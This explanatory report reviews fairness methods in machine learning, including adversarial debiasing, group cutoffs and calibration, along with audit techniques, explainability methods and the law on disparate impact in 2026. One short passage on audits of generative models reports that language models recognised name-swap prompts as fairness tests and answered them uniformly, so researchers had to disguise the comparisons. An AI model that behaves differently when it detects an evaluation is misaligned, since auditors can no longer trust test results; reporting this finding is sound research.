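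Suppose the predictor has two weights, ∇L_P is (1, 2), ∇L_A is (1, 0) and α is 0.5. The formula gives (1, 2) − (1, 0) − (0.5, 0) = (−0.5, 2). A small step of size s against this direction cuts the prediction error by about 3.5s and raises the adversary's error by 0.5s. An ordinary step would cut the prediction error by 5s but also cut the adversary's error by s.

This version aims for equal rates of favourable predictions across groups. To aim for equalized odds, the programmer also gives the adversary the true outcome. The adversary can then use what the outcome already reveals about the group, so training penalizes the predictor only for the extra information in its predictions.

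The two models can be hard to train together. According to Fairlearn's documentation, the predictor may end up giving everyone the same output. In its first example, on census data, the model predicted a low income for 98% of women and 48% of men. In a second example, the programmers raised α gradually, reduced the step size and checked the results during training. The gap fell from 49 percentage points to 13, though the model now predicted low incomes more often for men.

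CDEI found the method very effective for equal rates of favourable predictions, but not for equalized odds. On census data it reduced the gap in error rates only from 0.128 to 0.094, and on made-up recruiting data it widened the gap from 0.088 to 0.119.

The book's code trains this kind of model twice on the medical data. The adversary is off in the first run because the settings list "debias" twice, first as true and then as false, and Python keeps the last value. The second run turns the adversary on, but it also makes 25 passes through the data instead of 2 and uses a network with 16 hidden units instead of 200. A difference between the two results could come from any of these changes.

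### Separate cutoffs for each group

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, the paper that introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds, also shows how to achieve them by changing only the cutoffs. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores above 60, which includes 80% of the men who would repay but only 65% of the women who would. The lender can reach equal opportunity by lowering the women's cutoff until it approves 80% of the women who would repay. Other pairs of cutoffs would also equalize the two rates, for example at 70% or 90%, so the method chooses the pair with the lowest total cost of mistakes.

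The program needs past records of scores, groups and outcomes to set the cutoffs. After that it needs only each new applicant's score and group, so the method suits black-box models.

Equalized odds is harder because the false positive rates have to match too. Each cutoff gives a group one pair of rates, and there may be no cutoffs that give women and men the same pair unless the lender approves everyone or nobody. The lender can solve this by using two cutoffs for a group. It approves everyone above the higher one, refuses everyone below the lower one and decides the cases in between with a weighted coin flip.

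Random decisions cannot make predictions more accurate, so under equalized odds the group with the worst predictions limits how accurate the lender's decisions about the others can be. The loan model from the start of this report approved 80% of the men who would repay and 80% of the men who would default, so its decisions about men were no better than chance. If the lender had only those yes-or-no decisions, it could reach equalized odds only by making its decisions about women equally uninformative. It could approve a random 80% of women, for instance, but would then lend to 24 women who would default instead of 4. Hardt, Price and Srebro see a benefit in this, because it gives the lender a reason to improve its predictions for the group it understands least.

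In CDEI's tests, the method removed almost all of the gap in error rates on both data sets and lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. CDEI's main objection was that two identical people can get different decisions. If that is unacceptable, CDEI suggests reject option classification, which involves no randomness and changes only decisions near the cutoff, where the model's predictions are least certain. It gives members of the unprivileged group in that range the favourable outcome and members of the privileged group the unfavourable one.

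### Keeping the scores calibrated

A judge or doctor may want a trustworthy probability as well as a decision. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) looked for a way to equalize error rates across groups while keeping scores calibrated. Calibrated scores generally cannot equalize both false positive and false negative rates, so their method equalizes one of them or a weighted combination of the two.

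They measure errors on the scores themselves. A group's false negative cost is the average of 1 minus the score among people who have the outcome, so someone who has it and scored 0.7 contributes 0.3. The method takes the group with the lower cost and replaces the scores of some randomly chosen members with the group's base rate. If A is that group and B the other, the share of A's members who lose their scores is

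share = (cost of B − cost of A) / (cost of giving all of A the base rate − cost of A)

Suppose A's cost is 0.2, B's is 0.3 and A's base rate is 0.5. If everyone in A got the base rate as their score, A's cost would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The share of A that needs this score is therefore (0.3 − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2) = 1/3. Giving it to a random third of A raises A's cost to 2/3 × 0.2 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.3, the same as B's. The scores stay calibrated because half of the people in that third have the outcome, which matches their score of 0.5.

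Nobody in B gains anything from this, while people in A lose accuracy and their false positive cost rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Pleiss and colleagues object to their own method for these reasons, and also because it chooses at random who in A loses an accurate score. A hospital using it would sometimes discard a good estimate of a patient's risk. But Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated method can equalize the costs with fewer errors, unless someone finds a better model for B. They suggest collecting more data or better features for the group with the worse predictions.

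Sometimes the method cannot work. If B's cost were 0.6, even giving everyone in A the base rate would not raise A's cost far enough. Pleiss and colleagues ran into this problem with COMPAS when they tried to equalize the false positive costs of Black and white defendants. Doing so would have required giving white defendants scores less informative than their base rate.

This method and the separate cutoffs both use group membership when making a decision. Two applicants with the same score can get different treatment because one is a woman, which may be illegal. Adversarial debiasing can avoid this because only the adversary needs the protected attribute, so the finished predictor can run without it.

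### The book's COMPAS experiment

The chapter 6 code uses the COMPAS records, with race as the protected attribute. It trains a logistic regression on the defendants' records, then applies both post-processing methods to that model's outputs rather than to the COMPAS scores.

According to a note in the code, the gap between the groups was far larger in the regression's predictions than in the recorded outcomes. A 50% cutoff can widen a gap like this, and it can also reopen one after reweighing.

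The code fits each method on the validation data and then prints the gaps in false positive cost, false negative cost and favourable predictions on the training and test data. It sets the method of Pleiss and colleagues to equalize false positives. AIF360 treats not reoffending as the favourable outcome here, so a false positive is a defendant who was predicted not to reoffend but did. ProPublica used the term for a defendant who was predicted to reoffend but did not.

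### Does it help to intervene early?

Nielsen reports that most guidance favours intervening as early as possible, and programmers seem to agree. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found that 37.9% of the GitHub projects it examined used pre-processing and 17.2% used post-processing. Researchers have also paid less attention to post-processing, which accounts for only about 16% of studies on reducing bias according to *BiasGuard* (2025), though a method's popularity is weak evidence that it works.

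CDEI tried methods from all three stages on the same census data. The gap here is the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to have high incomes.

| Method | Stage | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.193 | 85.3% |
| Reweighing | Pre-processing | 0.099 | 84.2% |
| Learned fair representations | Pre-processing | 0.370 | 79.2% |
| Prejudice remover | In-processing | 0.059 | 80.6% |
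| Adversarial debiasing | In-processing | 0.025 | 83.4% |
| Reductions | In-processing | 0.013 | 83.8% |
| Reject option classification | Post-processing | 0.025 | 79.3% |

Reductions, the method with the smallest gap, turns the fairness requirement into a series of ordinary training problems with different penalties for different mistakes. The two pre-processing methods left the largest gaps, but results varied a lot within each stage. CDEI notes that more tuning might have improved some of the weaker methods.

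Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, ran a much larger comparison. They trained 11,000 models on six data sets: five from the US census bureau's American Community Survey, with up to 2.3 million records each, and the medical survey that Nielsen uses. They left out the COMPAS records because of measurement bias and other problems with how the data were gathered. They also rejected the German credit data from the book's chapter 3. That data set is small and old, and its coding errors make it impossible to recover a person's sex.

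Cruz and Hardt thought earlier comparisons had been unfair to post-processing in two ways. Researchers usually made it remove the whole gap in error rates between groups, while the other methods removed only part of the gap and so lost less accuracy. Some methods also started from a better underlying model. To fix the first problem, Cruz and Hardt wrote a version of post-processing that can stop at any chosen gap. To fix the second, they took each model trained for fairness and chose the group cutoffs that made it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. This step, which they call "unprocessing", shows how good the model's underlying scores are.

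They then picked the most accurate model for each data set and post-processed it to produce every size of gap. At every level of fairness, the post-processed model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error. Pre-processing did poorly, and learned fair representations achieved fairness only with a large loss of accuracy. Two of the in-processing methods took ten to a hundred times as long to train as an ordinary model, while finding the cutoffs for post-processing usually took a few seconds.

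This roughly matches an earlier proof by Hardt, Price and Srebro that post-processing comes close to the best possible equalized odds model if the original scores are close to the best possible scores. When the loss from a mistake is at most 1, the average extra loss per person is at most 2√2 × d. Here d is the largest difference, for any group, outcome and cutoff, between the share of people above the cutoff under the actual scores and under the ideal ones. If d is 0.01, the extra loss is at most about 0.028.

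This is strong evidence against a general rule of intervening early, but it has limits. Cruz and Hardt tested only equalized odds, and only on tabular data, where standard models probably get close to the best possible scores. Other researchers have constructed cases where post-processing does worse. A team that is not allowed to use group membership in its decisions cannot use the method that did best in Cruz and Hardt's tests.

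More recent work disagrees about the order. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) rates in-processing as typically the best compromise between accuracy and fairness, because it optimizes both at once. The survey also says that pre-processing often lacks strong guarantees about how much accuracy will be lost. These are general judgements, and for tabular data and equalized odds, Cruz and Hardt's experiments are better evidence.

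*Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) defends pre-processing because the changed data can go into any kind of model, whereas the later stages often depend on a particular model or procedure. This argument is fair for in-processing but less convincing for group cutoffs, which work with any model that produces scores.

To test whether large language models could replace these methods, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, compared eight traditional methods with eight ways of prompting a language model to make the predictions. The traditional methods came from all three stages and included adversarial debiasing and the method of Hardt, Price and Srebro. On data about income, reoffending and credit, they were on average 11.1% more accurate and did 48.3% to 59.6% better on the fairness metrics. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model far behind those of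 late 2026, but Li and colleagues found the same pattern with stronger models. The results suggest that the kinds of method Nielsen teaches were still worth using on data in tables, though the headline figures do not rank the three stages.

A method can also narrow the gap between groups by making performance worse for all of them. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) cites a study of image models in which the methods did this. Teams comparing methods should therefore check each group's accuracy as well as the gap.

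In a note in the book's chapter 4 code, Nielsen points out that methods from the later stages can still be applied after pre-processing, and suggests moving the 50% cutoff to recover some accuracy. This is an argument against any strict ranking, including the one Cruz and Hardt later published. Their results partly support her, because on three of the five census data sets the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a pre-processing or in-processing method. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* also found credit approval projects that combined all three stages.

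Fairness methods used at different stages need to target the same metric. Reweighing, for example, is meant to equalize approval rates across groups, while separate cutoffs for each group can equalize error rates (equalized odds). If the groups have different base rates, no model that predicts better than chance can do both. A team that reweighs its data and then sets cutoffs for equalized odds will therefore give up equal approval rates in the second step.

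## Auditing and explaining a finished model, and the limits of technical fixes

### Why good intentions are not enough

A model can still discriminate after a team has followed every recommended step, and Nielsen gave examples in her 2018 tutorial. In chapter 7 of the book, *Model Auditing for Fairness and Discrimination*, she asks readers to imagine being handed a finished system to evaluate. She argues for audits even when builders act in good faith, because some systems are so large or complex that the people who build them cannot foresee every problem or guarantee that there are none.

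In a white-box audit, the auditor can read the code and inspect the model's internals, while in a black-box audit they can only run the model and look at its outputs. Nielsen warns that a white-box audit may still be difficult, because a model can be hard to understand even when its internals are visible. The chapter covers three techniques for black-box audits.

### Changing one input

The simplest technique is to change one input and compare the outputs. The book's census code did this with one woman's recorded sex, but a proper audit would repeat the change for many people.

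Economists had already tested human employers in this way. In a 2004 paper, Bertrand and Mullainathan described sending fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* by Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026).

The altered record may describe an impossible person, such as a man whose family relationship is "wife". The test also misses proxies. If a lender ignores race but uses zip codes in a segregated city, changing an applicant's race will not change the decision.

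### Imitating the model

An auditor can also run many records through the black box, train a simple model such as a decision tree to predict the outputs, and then study the simple model instead. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) call this a "model of a model" in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*. Their trees for real data were too large to read, so they calculated how often each feature helped to decide a case.

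In *Distill-and-Compare* (2017), Tan, Caruana and colleagues adapted the idea for auditors who have only past scores and cannot run the model. The auditor trains one simple model to imitate the scores and another to predict the actual outcomes. Both models add up a separate contribution from each feature, so the auditor can subtract a feature's contribution in the outcome model from its contribution in the imitation model. A positive difference means that the black box assigns more risk to the feature than the outcomes justify.

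Tan and colleagues checked the method on a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. They gave the imitator 16 features, and it relied only on the eight that the police said they used. On COMPAS, the method indicated that the scores overstated risk for Black defendants and understated it for white defendants, compared with the recorded outcomes. But a further test suggested that the data lacked important features that COMPAS used, which might explain some of the difference.

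### Measuring indirect influence

Adler and colleagues designed the third technique to catch proxies. They leave the model alone and edit the data so that the other features no longer reveal the trait. Suppose the trait is sex and the median income is $30,000 for women and $50,000 for men. The woman and the man at the median both get a new income of $40,000, and the program does the same at every other rank. Income then says nothing about a person's sex, but the top earners in each group are still the top earners. The influence of the trait is the resulting loss of accuracy:

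influence = accuracy on the original data − accuracy on the edited data

If the original model was inaccurate, this measure is noisy, so Adler and colleagues instead count how many predictions stay the same. The table shows their results for a decision tree trained on US census data. The middle column comes from an earlier method that scrambles features at random and does not account for proxies.

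| Feature | Same predictions after scrambling | Same predictions after removing indirect influence |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 100% | 87% |
| Race | 100% | 92% |
| Education | 98% | 65% |

An auditor who only scrambled the columns would conclude that sex and race did not affect this tree's predictions. The last column suggests that they did, but it does not prove discrimination, because the editing also removes real differences between the groups that may help predict income. The method edits one column at a time, so a combination of columns may still reveal the trait.

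The book's code tries this technique on two datasets. The first is promotion exam results from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US Supreme Court case about firefighters. The second is a set of 1,000 made-up job applicants, in which women aged 50 or over need a score above 9,500 to get the job and everyone else needs more than 9,000. The code trains a model on these hiring decisions and audits it as a black box. By a rough calculation, though, the higher cutoff changes the outcome for only about five of the 1,000 applicants. An audit based on overall accuracy could easily miss a bias that small.

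### Audits of generative models

Name-swap tests are easy to run on language models but harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues asked 14 models whether to call back job applicants who differed only in name. The 2023 model GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model showed either no clear gap or a preference for Black-sounding names of up to 3.01 points.

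In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five current models on hiring, lending and medical triage. No difference between groups remained significant after statistical correction. The models always gave equal ranks to four applications that differed only in the names, and when asked, they nearly always identified such requests as fairness tests. To get informative rankings, the researchers therefore had to disguise the comparison among applications of varying quality.

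Results also depend on the task. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, found that the same model exceeded a 5% limit on stereotyped language for every group when it continued stories, but for none when it wrote HR memos. Proxies also remain a problem. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence that a résumé's prose can reveal an applicant's demographic group even with the identifying details removed.

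### Explanation as due process

Audits mostly compare groups. In chapter 8, *Interpretable Models and Explainability Algorithms*, Nielsen discusses arbitrary or opaque decisions, which can be unfair to anyone. Most countries protect people against such decisions by the government, partly through due process. Procedural due process is the right to a good decision-making process, and substantive due process is the right to a reasonable decision. Nielsen thinks the same concerns apply to decisions made by a model, even relatively unimportant ones.

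This standard can conflict with the group metrics. A lender can satisfy equalized odds by flipping weighted coins for borderline applicants, but it then has no meaningful reason to give an applicant who was refused because of the toss.

Nielsen distinguishes interpretation from explanation. An interpretable model is simple enough for people to follow how it actually produces its output. An after-the-fact explanation uses a second method to describe a model that may be too complex to follow. The book's code demonstrates one interpretable model and three explanation methods, all on the medical survey from chapter 5.

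### Four methods

Generalized linear rule models, which Wei and three colleagues introduced in 2019, are interpretable. The program looks for short rules, such as "over 60 and in poor health", and gives each a weight. A person's score depends on the total weight of the rules that apply to them, so anyone can check the sum. Training penalizes each rule by a fixed amount, plus a smaller amount for each condition in it. The book's code first sets these penalties to 0.005 and 0.001, then to 0.01 and 0.0001. The second setting favours fewer rules but allows more conditions in each.

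LIME, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), explains one prediction at a time. It makes many slightly altered copies of a person's record, runs them through the model and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. For each chosen person, the book's code lists the five features that matter most in the formula. The formula describes the model only for records similar to that person's, so someone with a very different record may need a different formula.

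SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee (2017), divides a prediction among the features. Suppose a model gives the average applicant a 50% chance of a loan and one woman a 90% chance. Knowing only her income would raise the prediction from 50% to 70%, and knowing only her savings would raise it to 60%. Income adds 20 points if we consider it first and 30 if we consider it second, so its SHAP value is the average, 25. Savings get 15 in the same way, and the two values add up to the 40-point difference. With many features there are too many orders to try, so the program estimates the values from a sample. The book's code tests only 100 combinations per person for 138 features, so its values are rough.

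ProtoDash, by Gurumoorthy and three colleagues, explains a prediction with examples instead of features. It picks a few real records that best represent the case being explained and gives each a weight. The book's code uses it on a person predicted to use little medical care, to find five similar people with the same prediction. The code then looks up their positions in the wrong table, so most or all of the people it displays are not the ones ProtoDash chose.

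Explanations can mislead, because a simple account of a complex model may leave out what drove a decision. In the 2022 question-and-answer session, Nielsen called herself a big believer in explainability but said that people sometimes overemphasize it. She pointed out that human decision makers leave a lot unexplained, and that the reasons they give can be pretexts. She did not think every model needed to be explainable, and added that some explanations confuse more than they help.

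### Fair models in unfair products

In chapter 11, Nielsen points out that a model usually ends up inside a product, such as a game, software for small government offices, or a report that managers use to allocate resources. She wants the people who write the code to think about these later uses. She mentions employees at Google and Amazon who had already done so and protested against their companies' government contracts, successfully at Google but less so at Amazon.

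The contents list includes several problems that no adjustment to a model's predictions would fix. One is products that work better for privileged people. Another is dark patterns, which are designs that trick users into choices they would not otherwise make. For example, a lender could approve men and women at equal rates and still use a confusing website to sell expensive insurance to the borrowers who know least about finance.

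*Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates a similar problem in hiring. A language model can perform equally well for every group on the usual tests, while the hiring process that uses its output selects fewer Black and Hispanic candidates than white ones. The paper also shows that users can change a model's fairness after its release by adjusting its settings. A team therefore needs to test the whole product as people will use it.

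### Law as the arbiter

Nielsen opens chapter 12 with a provocation. She calls law "the ultimate arbiter" of which fairness concerns count when people build models, and she welcomes this. She gives four reasons why markets will not deliver fairness by themselves:

- People buy for economic reasons. Many say they care deeply about privacy, for instance, but in experiments they will not pay even small amounts to protect it.
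- Buyers lack the information or technical training to judge whether a product is fair.
- The people whom an unfair product harms most may have little influence in its market. Courts choose tools like COMPAS, for example, and defendants do not.
- Digital products shape markets and culture as well as responding to them, so existing demand is a poor check on what companies build.

These are good reasons to have laws about fairness, but not to treat the law as the final authority, because legislators and regulators can also lack technical knowledge or neglect people with little influence. Legal requirements can also change quickly, as they have since Nielsen wrote the book.

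### Where the law stands in late 2026

Zollo and colleagues summarise the two main doctrines of US discrimination law. Disparate treatment means making a decision because of someone's race, sex or other protected trait. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage. An employer can defend such a rule on business grounds, but must give it up if a less discriminatory alternative would work as well. Metrics such as the disparate impact ratio are mainly relevant to disparate impact claims.

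Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told them to give such enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job discrimination complaints, then decided to close by the end of September any complaints based only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations for organisations that receive its funding.

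But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue employers for disparate impact under the Civil Rights Act. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI software for screening job applicants, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers, as Gao and colleagues report. A US company that ignores disparate impact therefore faces less risk from regulators but can still lose in court.

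The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk, so their makers will have to assess and monitor them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect that July and postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the rules for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. EU discrimination law still applies in the meantime.

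In their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023), Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that fairness should go beyond legal compliance. The recent changes strengthen their case, because a company that defined fairness by US federal enforcement could have dropped its disparate-impact tests in 2025 even though its model treated applicants exactly as before. Nielsen's advice in 2022 was closer to this view than her provocation suggests, since she described long-standing legal standards as the least that algorithms should meet.
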